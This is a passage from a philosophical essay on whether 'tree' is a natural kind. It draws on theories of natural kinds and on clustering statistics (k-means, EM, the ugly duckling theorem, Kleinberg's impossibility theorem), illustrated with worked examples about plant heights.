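One remedy is to take natural properties from every level of science, not only physics, as Jonathan Schaffer argued in "Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties" (2004). Botany could then supply "secondary growth" as a natural property, and "tree" could be defined from it in a few steps. But botany might also supply a more natural candidate for the meaning of "tree", the property of being self-supporting, which shrubs have too.

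### What would hold trees together?

Neither Quine nor Lewis explains why properties cluster. That question is central to Boyd's theory of natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which he presented in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) and several related papers.

Boyd's account starts with a family of properties that occur together more often than chance would predict, which must have a cause. Some of the properties may promote the others, or an underlying mechanism may maintain them all. Boyd compared both to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature steady. A kind is a cluster of properties sustained by such a process, and no single property has to be present in every member. Because the process is imperfect, some objects will have only part of the cluster, so Boyd's theory implies that membership in a kind will sometimes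 be indeterminate.

Living things usually form clusters because of heredity. Robins resemble one another because they inherit their genes from one interbreeding population, and apples do so for much the same reason. A single variety of apple also depends on people. Growers propagate Gala trees by grafting, because a tree grown from a Gala seed would bear a different sort of apple. Without growers the cluster would disperse within a few generations, but while they keep grafting, we can reliably infer what one Gala is like from another. A category can therefore depend on human activity and still correspond to a real cluster.

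Competition for light may explain why height, wood and long life occur together in trees. Heredity cannot, because trees have no ancestor that only they share. A plant in a crowded wood has to grow tall to reach the light, and a tall stem will buckle unless it is made of something stiff, such as wood. A trunk takes years to build, so growing one is worthwhile only if the plant lives for a long time. Each of these traits makes the others worthwhile, and the same pressures could act separately on unrelated lineages.

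If that is the mechanism, its effect should be strong under a closed canopy and weak in open scrub, which fits one of Scheffer and colleagues' explanations for the shortage of species of medium height. The mechanism fits the stem measurements less well. The risk of buckling looks very much like one of Boyd's mechanisms, but it also acts on shrubs, so it holds together a broader kind than "tree".

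Carl Craver argued in "Mechanisms and Natural Kinds" (2009) that human interests help decide when two mechanisms are of the same type, and therefore how many there are. Many island plants become treelike on fairly bare ground, while a beech grows tall in the shade of its neighbours. If both are cases of "selection for height", trees may have a single mechanism. If the difference matters, they have several and, on a strict reading of Boyd, "tree" covers several kinds. Slater's "Natural Kindness" (2015) questions whether a mechanism is either sufficient or necessary for a kind. It proposes that a kind needs only a stable cluster of properties, some of which are a reliable guide to the rest. "Tree" does better on this test, because a tall, woody plant is very likely to be many years old, whatever mechanism made it tall.

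### Several right answers

Boyd allowed that different sciences might need different kinds, but John Dupré's promiscuous realism goes much further. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993) and earlier papers, he argued that classifications don't all have to capture the same relation of sameness. Putnam's theory of names assumes that the sample has one underlying nature. Dupré replied that an organism shares one set of properties with its relatives, another with the organisms it can breed with, and another with those that live the way it does, and that nothing in the organism makes one of these sets its underlying nature.

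The view suits apples fairly well. A seedling in a hedge might have mostly domestic ancestry and fruit four centimetres across. A geneticist tracing how orchard genes escape has good reason to count it as a domestic apple, while a gardener who wants fruit for jelly has good reason to count it as a crab apple. Dupré would not ask which of them is right, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the question.

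Dupré's promiscuous realism may count too many groupings as real kinds. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, discusses the view under the heading "The menace of triviality". If a kind requires only a real similarity among its members, plants with an odd number of leaves qualify. Dupré can reply that this grouping serves no purpose, but purposes depend on people, so a conventionalist might question how far the view is still realist.

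Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, accepts that kinds depend on purposes. He suspects that the search for one theory of all natural kinds is futile, and recommends studying each kind together with the human aims behind it, which may be environmental, ethical or political as well as scientific. The five-metre threshold for forests could be studied this way. A government that wants to report its timber and one that wants to protect its scrubland could both have good, non-botanical reasons for their thresholds.

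### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett's test, whether something helps us to predict anything, could exclude the odd-leaved plants. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) asks whether beliefs are real, and approaches the question by comparing two abstract objects. A chair's centre of gravity is a point where there may be no matter. "Dennett's lost sock centre" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he ever lost. Both are exactly defined, and neither exists any more than the other. But the centre of gravity helps to predict when the chair will topple, while the sock centre doesn't help to predict anything. Dennett thinks scientists who call centres of gravity real have this sort of usefulness in mind.

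He makes the idea precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. To transmit it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form alternating black and white bars, with some errors, the sender can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of this sort is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. How much it saves depends on the noise. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the most efficient code for the exceptions takes on average $900 \times H(p)$ bits, where

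$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This takes about 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and about 730 when 25 per cent are. When half are wrong, it takes all 900, and there is no longer a pattern to describe.

The same calculation works for plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey records six yes-or-no features for each of 1,000 plants, and that half the plants have any given feature. Listing the answers takes 6,000 bits. But suppose the plants belong to two equally common types, trees with all six features and shrubs with none, and that a plant differs from its type on any given feature 5 per cent of the time. Recording each plant's type takes one bit, and recording where it differs takes about 1.7 more, so the survey shrinks to about 2,700 bits, plus a few to describe the types. If the surveyor instead labels each plant by whether it has an odd or even number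 of leaves, the total rises to 7,000 bits, because the label adds one bit per plant and doesn't help predict any of the features.

Dennett did not think there had to be one best pattern. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. Both grow rich. Brown may insist that some of what Jones calls noise is really pattern, but Jones can point to his winnings and to how little work he does. Similarly, one botanist might sort a valley's plants into trees and shrubs and tolerate the exceptions, while another uses five growth forms and has fewer exceptions. Dennett would say that both patterns exist and that the choice between them is practical.

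Goodman's problem arises again here, because the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. A language with a short word for "orapple" makes some odd descriptions short. A different difficulty concerns Dennett's treatment of a simple high-level model as a compressed record of what a system does in detail. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this reading and undermines the usual case for calling the patterns real. Even if that is right, the contrast with the sock centre remains, since "tree" would still help people to predict things and the odd-leaved class would not.

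### Kinds as models and as causes

Ellen Clarke, a philosopher of biology, goes further than Dennett and compares kind concepts to scientific models, which distort their subject in useful ways. She says a kind goes beyond the facts, as a line on a graph goes beyond the dots it connects. When Socrates died, he probably stopped talking before he stopped thinking, and stopped breathing before his heart stopped. People choose one moment in that interval and call it his death. Biologists could even have decided that a dog's life begins with the egg or sperm, before fertilisation. Clarke concludes that data alone never determine a concept's boundaries.

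The comparison with a graph also counts against the stronger reading of Clarke's claim, because although many lines pass near a set of dots, most miss them badly. Clarke agrees that the evidence makes some choices sillier than others. Her claim is also less striking for "lithium" than for "tree". She says that no experiment can determine whether a substance is lithium, because people must first choose the boundaries of "lithium". But once chemists decide to sort atoms by their number of protons, every atom clearly belongs to one element, whereas foresters who decide to sort plants by height must still choose a minimum height for trees.

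Kendig (2024), in *Naturalness in the Making*, applies the question to the parts of a plant. Goethe's 1790 model, which textbooks still use, divides plants into leaf, root and stem, and no part can belong to two of these categories. In 1950 the botanist Agnes Arber proposed instead that a leaf is a partial shoot, one that does not become a whole shoot. Rolf Sattler later allowed for intermediates between the categories. For example, some growths on the leaves of one begonia are leaves, others are hairs, and others are something in between. Botanists who use different models therefore disagree about what the natural parts are, and Kendig concludes that naturalness is "made and remade" as scientists use and revise their models.

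This matters for trees because most definitions of "tree" rely on counting stems. The effect is probably small, since the disputes are about unusual plants and nobody doubts that an oak's trunk is a stem. Kendig also accepts that natural phenomena constrain all the models. Arber and Sattler objected to Goethe's scheme partly because real plants, such as the bladderworts, did not fit it.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi gives the world a larger role. In *Naturalizing Kinds*, he identifies natural kinds with the kinds that science can discover, and rejects the view that they must have a microphysical essence, since few scientific categories have one. He proposes that kinds are nodes in causal networks, places where causal paths meet because a few core properties regularly cause many others. "Apple" has a strong claim to be a node, because inherited instructions for building the fruit cause its core, its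 flesh and much of its taste. "Tree" also has a claim, though it is often harder to see on Boyd's account. Different causes may make an oak and a pine tall and woody, but their height and wood have much the same effects, such as shade, cooler soil, nesting sites and fallen timber.

### The plant in between

Locke used boundary cases as evidence that people make the boundaries. One of his examples is an abbot of Saint Martin who was so misshapen at birth that those present debated whether to baptise him, then provisionally declared him a man. Locke reasoned that people would not give different answers in such cases if nature had set precise limits to the species. This inference is weak, because people can disagree about a boundary that exists, as they did about whether whales are fish. It is stronger when people still disagree when they have all the facts, as the two gardeners do about their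 three-metre plant.

Lewis and Boyd would probably both leave that plant undecided, for different reasons. Lewis attributed the vagueness to language, because "tree" could stand for many precise classes and speakers have never chosen one. Boyd thought that some cases would stay open even if scientists knew all the facts, and that a stricter definition could make the category worse. A limit at exactly four metres would separate nearly identical plants, and no explanation in botany needs that distinction. A forester who adopted the limit could classify plants quickly, but the category would be a less natural kind. On Khalidi's view, a three-metre plant may have less of everything that makes trees a node. For example, it casts less shade and drops less wood than a taller tree.

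Dennett treats a boundary case as noise, which takes extra bits to describe. In the imaginary survey, a typical tree with all six features takes about 1.4 bits. A plant with three of the features takes about 14 bits whether the surveyor labels it a tree or a shrub, more than twice as many as listing its features one by one. The labels still shorten the description of the whole valley as long as such plants are rare. If most plants were like that one, the surveyor would do better to drop the labels and record the features.

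It may also be indeterminate whether a category is natural. Henry Taylor argues that emotions and concepts are neither determinately natural kinds nor determinately not. "Tree" might be in the same position. The category supports a fair number of predictions and may have a sustaining mechanism in some places but not others, and philosophers who propose tests for natural kinds disagree about how much of this is enough.

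## Do the data alone pick out one way of clustering?

The surveyor in the imaginary valley knew in advance that there were two types of plant and what each was like. But a botanist who starts with only a list of measurements can't work out the average height of the trees until she knows which plants are trees, and she can't tell which plants are trees until she knows roughly how tall trees are.

### Computing memberships and averages in turn

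Statisticians deal with this by guessing one of the two and then improving each in turn. The simplest such method is k-means, in which the user chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the computer looks for a centre for each. It uses hard assignment, which places each object wholly in one cluster. Suppose five plants are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 metres tall, and the botanist asks for two clusters. She starts with a poor guess that puts the centres at 1 and 2 metres.

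1. The 1-metre plant is nearest to the lower centre and the other four are nearest to the upper one. The average heights of these groups are 1 and 5.75 metres, which become the new centres.
2. The 2-metre plant is now nearer to the lower centre, so it changes groups. The averages become 1.5 and 7.
3. The 4-metre plant is 2.5 metres from the lower centre and 3 from the upper one, so it changes groups too. The averages become 2.33 and 8.5.
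4. Every plant is now nearest to the centre of its own group. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) defines k-means by the quantity it is meant to minimise, the sum of the squared distances between each object and the centre of its cluster. In the example, the sum falls from 32.75 to 14.5 and then to about 5.2. Reassigning the plants and recomputing the averages never raise the sum, and five plants can be divided in only a finite number of ways, so the procedure must eventually stop, though not necessarily at the lowest possible sum.

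The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, fits a mixture model in much the same way but uses soft assignment, which gives each object a probability of belonging to each cluster. In the expectation step, the computer uses the current means, spreads and shares to calculate these probabilities, with the formula given earlier for the three-metre plant. In the maximisation step, it uses the probabilities to recalculate the parameters. If $x_i$ is the height of plant $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability of belonging to the tall cluster, the new mean of that cluster is

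$$\mu_T = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose the botanist guesses means of 2 and 8 metres and equal shares. To keep the arithmetic short, she fixes both standard deviations at 2 metres, although the full algorithm would re-estimate them. The five probabilities of belonging to the tall cluster add up to 2.18, and the heights weighted by these probabilities add up to 17.64, so the tall cluster's new mean is about 8.08 metres. Its new share is 2.18 out of 5, or 44 per cent.

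| Round | Short mean (m) | Tall mean (m) | Tall share | Probability of "tall" for plants of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 50% | 0%, 1%, 18%, 99%, 100% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 8.08 | 44% | 0%, 1%, 12%, 98%, 100% |
| 3 | 2.32 | 8.21 | 42% | 0%, 1%, 10%, 98%, 99% |
| Final | 2.35 | 8.29 | 41% | 0%, 1%, 9%, 97%, 99% |

The two methods nearly agree about these plants. The main difference is that under EM the 4-metre plant still counts a little towards the tall cluster's average, so a boundary case can affect the parameters of both clusters.

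### Is this circular?

John Wentworth thinks that a concept such as "dog" works roughly like a cluster in a model of this kind. One of his readers objected that this account is circular. A definition of "dog" shouldn't require someone to know already which things are dogs, but to find the general properties of dogs, somebody must first collect a set of dogs. The reader didn't think that clusters in feature space solved the problem. There are almost endless properties to measure, and a person who chooses fur, bark and genomes does so because she already knows what dogs are like. The choice of properties would then depend on the concept being explained, just as the choice of objects did.

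Wentworth answered the two halves of this objection differently. On the choice of objects, he compared clustering to a pair of equations. Suppose all we know about two numbers is that $x = 2y$ and $y = x/2$. These are the same equation, so they don't determine the numbers, which is what people normally mean by a circular definition. But if $x = 2y$ and $y = x - 3$, then $x$ must be 6 and $y$ must be 3, even though each equation defines one number in terms of the other. In clustering, one equation gives the memberships in terms of the data and the parameters, and another gives the parameters in terms of the data and the memberships. Because these equations differ, Wentworth expects only a few separate solutions that satisfy both.

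His claim holds for the five plants. There are 15 ways to divide them into two groups, and in 14 of these, at least one plant is nearer to the other group's average than to its own group's. Both equations are satisfied only when the plants of 1, 2 and 4 metres form one group and those of 8 and 9 metres form the other. The botanist will reach this division whichever two plants she uses as her first centres, without needing any prior idea of a tree.

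Wentworth grants that the equations don't help us choose which properties to use as axes, because they take the axes as given. He suggests looking for stable clusters, which appear under most wide selections of axes, so it doesn't matter much which selection a person makes. For example, someone who clusters animals by their genomes will find a cluster of dogs, and so will someone who clusters them by face, fur and bark.

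### Two stable solutions and a change of scale

The first half of Wentworth's reply depends on how few solutions there are and how much they differ. If the 4-metre plant grows to 5 metres, k-means has two solutions instead of one. A botanist who starts with the two shortest plants as centres gets a tall group that includes the 5-metre plant and averages 7.33 metres. If she starts with the two tallest, the plant is in the short group and the tall group averages 8.5 metres. The sum of squared distances is about 9.2 for both solutions, so it can't be used to choose between them. EM has a solution that avoids the choice by giving the plant a 50 per cent probability of belonging to each cluster.

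This isn't much of a problem for Wentworth, because he claims only that there are a few solutions and that they mostly match. The two clusterings here agree about four of the five plants and differ on the one that gardeners would be most likely to disagree about.

With a second axis, two solutions can disagree much more. Suppose four plants cover every combination of two heights (2 and 6 metres) and two leaf lengths (3 and 5 centimetres). One solution groups them by height and the other by leaf length. Both are stable, because every plant is nearest to the centre of its own group. But knowing a plant's group in one solution doesn't help the botanist predict its group in the other.

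She could choose the division with the smaller sum of squares, but her choice would depend on her units, as the distances in the valley did. If she measures leaf length in centimetres, the sum is 4 for the division by height and 16 for the division by leaf length, so she would choose the division by height. If she measures it in millimetres, the sums are 400 and 16, so she would choose the division by leaf length.

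One defence of clustering against this example is that the four plants don't form two clusters, because neither height nor leaf length helps to predict the other. With a hundred plants near each corner, a botanist who asked for four clusters could find the same four in either unit. Another defence is that a mixture model can estimate a separate spread for each cluster on each axis. If a change of unit multiplies the leaf lengths by ten, it also multiplies their estimated spreads by ten, and each plant's probability of belonging to each cluster stays the same.

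The second defence works only if the whole axis stretches evenly. A botanist might reasonably think that growing from 1 metre to 2 is as large a change as growing from 4 to 8, and so measure height in doublings. The original five plants, of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 metres, are then at 0, 1, 2, 3 and about 3.2. The division with the smallest sum of squares now puts the 4-metre plant with the tall plants, whereas in metres it put it with the short ones. Estimating the spreads doesn't remove the difficulty, because a bell curve in metres is no longer a bell curve in doublings. Biologists use both scales, and the five heights alone give no reason to prefer either.

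Adding an axis can have the same effect as stretching one. If the botanist records both each plant's height and the length of its shadow when the two are equal, height counts twice in every squared distance, as if she had multiplied it by √2 (about 1.4). Someone who treats each base of a plant's DNA as a separate axis, as in Yudkowsky's space, may therefore give ancestry far more influence than height without meaning to.

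Wentworth's appeal to stability works better for apples than for trees. Apples and oranges differ in ancestry, anatomy and taste, so someone who had never heard of either could measure almost anything about them and find the same two groups. With trees, the grouping depends heavily on the axes chosen. A mulberry belongs with the nettles by ancestry but with the maples by form, and the stem measurements that Castorena and colleagues made don't separate trees from shrubs. One could ask for stability only across axes of size and form, but the reader's objection then applies again, because it is hard to see why anyone would pick those axes without already having trees in mind.

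Hennig doubts that a computer could ever make this choice of variables. Suppose a school has its students' marks in science and humanities and some facts about their backgrounds. It could cluster the students by any of these or by all of them, and the groups would mean something different each time. Some methods discard variables that don't seem to help form clusters, but the variable that forms the neatest clusters may have nothing to do with what the school wants to know.

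### How many clusters?

In all these examples, the botanist also told the computer how many clusters to find. She can't choose the number by minimising the sum of squares, because that sum reaches zero when every plant has its own cluster. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes a common remedy, the elbow method. In this version, she would find the lowest possible sum for each number of clusters, then choose the number at which adding the last cluster reduces the sum by the largest factor.

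For plants of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9 metres, the lowest sums for one to four clusters are 50.8, 5.17, 1 and 0.5. Going from one cluster to two divides the sum by almost 10, going to three divides it by about 5, and going to four only halves it. The method therefore gives two clusters. If the middle plant is 5 metres tall instead, the sums are 50, 9.17, 1 and 0.5. The largest factor now comes from going from two clusters to three, so the method gives three clusters, and the middle plant, which was grouped with the short ones, gets its own. Such jumps are to be expected with five plants and would be rarer in larger samples, but comparing ratios rather than, say, differences is also a choice. Comparing differences would give two clusters for the second set of plants too, because going from one to two reduces the sum by about 41 and going from two to three reduces it by only about 8.

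### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if the botanist counted every property there is, instead of choosing axes, all things would be equally similar. He called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because a swan would have as much in common with an ugly duckling as with another swan.

A small case is enough to show why. Take an oak, a pine and a lavender bush, and treat a property simply as the set of plants that have it. Each plant is either in a given set or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets:

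- one that contains none of the plants
- three that contain one plant each: the oak, the pine or the lavender
- three that contain two plants each: oak and pine, oak and lavender, or pine and lavender
- one that contains all three.

The oak and the pine share exactly two of these properties, the one that belongs to just the two of them and the one that belongs to all three objects. The oak and the lavender also share exactly two, as do the pine and the lavender. With $n$ objects, a property shared by a given pair may or may not belong to each of the other $n - 2$ objects. Every pair therefore shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, whatever the objects are.

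Two ordinary words, "tall" and "cones", are enough to define all eight properties, even those that may look like tricks. The oak and the pine are tall, and only the pine has cones. "Tall" covers the oak and the pine, and "without cones" covers the oak and the lavender. The pine and the lavender share the property of being either short or cone-bearing, which sounds contrived only because English has no single word for it. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue emeralds as examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

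Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* examines how to avoid this conclusion. One response is to measure resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. But each pair of plants shares two properties, and four more belong to only one of the pair, so every pair still scores one third. The problem arises here with only eight properties, though philosophers often present it as one about infinity, since any two things share infinitely many properties. Another response is to deny that every predicate corresponds to a real property. Blumson argues that many theories with fewer properties still make every resemblance equal. David Armstrong's theory, for instance, allows properties joined by "and" but not by "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two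 different things resemble each other at all.

Blumson himself proposes keeping all the properties but weighting them by how natural or important they are. If "tall" has a weight of 3, "without cones" a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of zero, the oak's resemblance to the pine is three quarters and its resemblance to the lavender is one quarter. Swapping the two weights reverses the result. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes setting the weights without regard to anyone's interests, by giving a property more weight if a shorter computer program can generate the set of things that have it. Goodman's problem arises here too, since a program's length depends on the programming language.

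Watanabe's theorem shows that similarity depends on both the properties things have and how those properties are weighted, not that similarity is an illusion. The weighting might reflect human interests or, if Lewis is right about naturalness, the world itself. Every clustering of plants in this section relied on such a weighting, because a botanist who plots only height and leaf length gives every other property a weight of zero.

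### Three conditions that no method can meet

Even when everyone agrees on the distances between objects, there is a further difficulty in choosing how to turn distances into clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three conditions that a good method might be expected to meet:

1. Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
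2. Richness: for every way of dividing up the objects, there are some distances that would make the method divide them that way.
3. Consistency: if objects in the same cluster move closer together or stay put, and objects in different clusters move further apart or stay put, the clusters don't change.

Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three conditions, though each sounds harmless. Suppose there are three plants, A, B and C. Richness means that some distances make the method put all three in separate clusters, say 5 from A to B, 6 from A to C and 7 from B to C. It also means that other distances make the method put A and B together and leave C alone, say 1, 4 and 4. Multiplying this second set by ten gives 10, 40 and 40, and by scale invariance A and B must still be together. But every distance is now larger than in the first set, where all three plants were separate, so by consistency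 they must still be separate. The same contradiction arises with any other numbers, because one can always multiply the second set until each distance exceeds the matching one in the first.

A method can meet any two of the conditions. Suppose a botanist links every pair of plants less than two units apart and counts each connected chain as a cluster. Her method is rich and consistent, but it is not scale-invariant, because doubling all the distances can change the clusters. If she instead links the closest plants first and stops when two clusters remain, the method is scale-invariant and consistent, but it is not rich, because it always produces two clusters.

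In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David reject the common view that Kleinberg's theorem rules out a general theory of clustering. They think the consistency condition is stronger than its motivation justifies. If clusters become tighter and further apart, our confidence in them shouldn't fall, but they need not remain the best clusters, because another division may have improved even more. Suppose six tight, evenly spaced groups of plants move apart into three widely separated pairs, with no two groups getting closer. The six groups are still as distinct as before, but three clusters now look better.

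Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to a score for clusterings rather than to a method that chooses one. Consistency now requires only that shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them never worsens a clustering's score. They prove that scores can meet all three revised conditions. One of their examples divides each object's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, then averages the results. A low average is better because it means few objects lie between clusters. Doubling every distance leaves these ratios unchanged, so the score is scale-invariant.

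This answers Kleinberg, but only by making a weaker demand. Many different scores meet the conditions, and they can rank the same clusterings differently, so a botanist who wants a single answer still has to choose a score. Cohen-Addad and colleagues made a stronger demand. They required the best clustering to stay the best, but only when the elbow method recommends the same number of clusters before and after the change. The linking method meets their revised conditions for any data, but their proof covers k-means only when the clusters are similar in size and very well separated, with each object more than 5.3 times as far from every other centre as from its own. Hardly anyone would disagree about the clusters in such data. The five plants don't qualify, because the 4-metre plant is less than three times as far from the tall centre as from the short one.

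Kleinberg's theorem is about methods that must work for every conceivable set of distances. It does not settle whether all sensible methods would divide real plants the same way, given the actual distances between them, as they may for apples and oranges.

### Clusters for a purpose

The statistician Hennig thinks it is a mistake to search for a single best clustering method. He argues that the "true" clusters depend on what the researcher wants them for. He lists thirteen properties that people want clusters to have, such as small differences within a cluster, wide gaps between clusters, a centre that represents the members well, and stability when new data arrive. Some of these properties conflict. A dense region can be long and winding, so that its two ends are very different. If each cluster has to lie close to its centre, the researcher may need to split a region that has no gap.

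Hennig constructs an artificial distribution from five bell curves to show how much the answers can differ. Some of the curves overlap so much that the distribution has only four peaks, and with a suitable threshold it has three dense regions. K-means with five clusters gives yet another answer, because it splits widely spread curves and merges compact ones. More data would not help, because the distribution is known exactly. Hennig thinks that even the odd-looking k-means division could be the true one for someone who needs five centres that represent all the points as closely as possible. The owner of a large image collection might need this, for example, to show visitors one typical picture from each group.

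The five bell curves generated the data, but Hennig argues that this makes them the real clusters only if a mixture model is exactly right, which statisticians don't believe of any real data. A distribution very close to a mixture of two bell curves may be even closer to a mixture of many more, and telling the difference could take an enormous sample. The number of "true" clusters would then depend on details too small for anyone to notice.

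Hennig distinguishes between realist aims, where researchers want to discover a real structure, and constructive aims, where they want a convenient way to divide things up. A company that groups its customers for advertising has a constructive aim, and it can group them even if they vary continuously. Biologists who want to identify species have a realist aim, but they still have to decide how the structure they are looking for would show up in the data. If a species is a population whose members can interbreed, its members may live far apart and vary widely, so k-means, which penalises large differences within a cluster, would be a poor choice. Real categories may also not form clusters in a particular data set. The difference between men and women is real, but their answers to an attitude survey may not form two clusters.

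By these standards, the forester who wants timber and the ecologist who wants to know how plants compete can justifiably find different clusters in the same valley. Hennig would ask each to state her aim and explain how her method serves it. He thinks this openness makes clustering scientific, even when people reach different results.

Hennig calls himself a constructivist, someone who holds that people construct their categories, but he still thinks observation should guide classification. He adopts the philosopher Hasok Chang's definition of reality as whatever is not subject to one's will, and he grants that people find some distinctions almost impossible to avoid when they deal with "reality outside our control". He thinks talk of natural kinds is valuable because it describes this experience, though he rejects the idea that some categories have a special authority from matching a world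 independent of observers. Researchers he has advised often found, once they saw their clusters, that they had asked for the wrong thing, and he thinks they should be ready to change their aims in response. He also warns them not to pick variables just because they produce the clusters they were hoping for.

The world still has a good deal of influence over the clusters. A botanist can choose whether to measure stem length and thickness or leaf shape, and whether to look for gaps or for typical examples. But once she decides to look for gaps in stem proportions, the plants determine where those gaps are.

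## What do boundary cases do to the parameters of a cluster?

Even after a botanist has chosen her axes and her method, some plants lie between the clusters. A simple argument that these plants leave the average height of trees undetermined works for one common way of defining the average but fails for another. The argument is that the average depends on which plants are trees, so if nothing settles whether some plants are trees, nothing settles the average either. The same reasoning would apply to the cluster's other parameters, such as its spread and its share of all plants.

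### Ten doubtful plants

Suppose a wood contains ninety clear trees, with a mean height of 15 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. It also contains ten doubtful plants, with a mean height of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the botanist counts the doubtful plants as trees, the mean height of the trees falls from 15 metres to (90 × 15 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 13.9 metres.

Including the doubtful plants also raises the standard deviation, from 5 metres to about 5.8. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The new mean is 1.1 metres below the clear trees' own mean, so their average squared distance from the new mean is 25 + 1.1² = 26.21. For the doubtful plants, the average is 1 + 9.9² = 99.01. The clear trees are nine tenths of the combined group and the doubtful plants one tenth, so the new variance is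 0.9 × 26.21 + 0.1 × 99.01 = 33.49.

The same steps give general formulas. Let $\varepsilon$ be the doubtful plants' share of the enlarged group, and let $d$ be the difference between the mean of the clear trees, $\mu_c$, and the mean of the doubtful plants. If the two standard deviations are $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$, then

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_c - \varepsilon d$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_c^2 + \varepsilon\,\sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

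The last term appears because the clear trees' mean is $\varepsilon d$ from the new mean and the doubtful plants' mean is $(1-\varepsilon)d$ from it. Squaring these distances, weighting each square by its group's share and adding the results gives $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$.

Counting boundary cases widens a cluster only if $(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ is greater than $\sigma_c^2 - \sigma_b^2$. If the ten plants averaged 10 metres instead of 4, counting them would lower the mean to 14.5 metres and the standard deviation very slightly, to 4.98, because their heights are so similar. Counting them changes the cluster's share of the plants whatever their heights. If the wood also contains a hundred clear shrubs, trees make up either 45 or 50 per cent of its plants, depending on whether the ten count as trees.

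A larger survey would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the two averages. The error in the mean is typically about half a metre with ninety trees and about five centimetres with nine thousand, but if a tenth of the plants are still doubtful, the gap is still 1.1 metres. The botanist could compromise by counting each doubtful plant as half a tree, which gives a mean of 14.4 metres. As long as every doubtful plant is shorter than 13.9 metres, the boundary cases can only move the mean between 13.9 and 15 metres, whatever weights between zero and one the botanist gives them.

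### The bias of hard assignment

In this example, somebody had already separated the clear trees from the doubtful plants. Suppose instead that the botanist has only a list of heights, and a computer finds the clusters by either hard or soft assignment. To compare the two methods without sampling error, suppose also that there is unlimited data from two equally common clusters. Each has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are −1 and +1. If one unit is two metres and zero is a height of eight metres, the short plants average six metres and the tall ones ten.

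Because the clusters mirror each other, hard assignment splits the population at zero. The plants above zero have a mean of about 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.80, although the tall cluster's true mean and standard deviation are both 1. In metres, the computer estimates a mean height of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 1.6 for tall plants, when the true values are 10 and 2.

The error arises because the cut swaps plants between the clusters. About 16 per cent of the tall cluster is below zero, at −0.53 on average, and the cut puts these plants in the short group. It also puts an equal number of plants from the short cluster, at +0.53 on average, in the tall group. Replacing 16 per cent of the tall group with plants that are on average 1.05 units taller raises its mean by about 0.17. The group also loses its lower tail, so the tall cluster looks more uniform than it is.

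For true means at $-m$ and $+m$, the mean above the cut is

$$2\varphi(m) + m\,(2\Phi(m) - 1)$$

where $\varphi(m)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $m$ and $\Phi(m)$ is the area under it to the left of $m$. The average squared distance from zero is $1 + m^2$ on both sides of the cut, so subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

| True means | Share of each cluster beyond the cut | Means found by hard assignment | Spread found (true value 1) |
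|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (really one cluster) | 50% | ±0.80 | 0.60 |
| ±0.5 | 31% | ±0.90 | 0.67 |
| ±1 | 16% | ±1.17 | 0.80 |
| ±2 | 2.3% | ±2.02 | 0.97 |
| ±3 | 0.1% | ±3.00 | 1.00 |

The bias shrinks as the clusters move apart, because the tails of a bell curve thin out very quickly and fewer plants lie beyond the cut. When the population is a single cluster, a botanist who looks for two will still find two, with centers 1.6 units apart.

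Bryant and Williamson (1978) showed in *Asymptotic-Behavior of Classification Maximum Likelihood Estimates* that this sort of bias is general. If a method assigns each observation wholly to one class while searching for the most likely parameters, its estimates are asymptotically biased, so the error remains however large the sample grows. Their examples included normal clusters and a problem in genetics. They found that the bias can be severe, but that it is hard to say in simple terms when it will be.

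Soft assignment avoids the bias in this example. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the distributions of tall and short plants. If the computer already has the right parameters, it gives a plant at $x$ the probability $f_T(x)/(f_T(x)+f_S(x))$ of being tall. To find the tall cluster's mean, it weights each plant by this probability. Plants at $x$ occur with frequency $\tfrac12(f_T(x)+f_S(x))$, so the sum in brackets cancels and the weighted average is the mean of $f_T$, which is 1. The calculation therefore returns the true parameters, even though it is still uncertain which cluster the plants near zero belong to.

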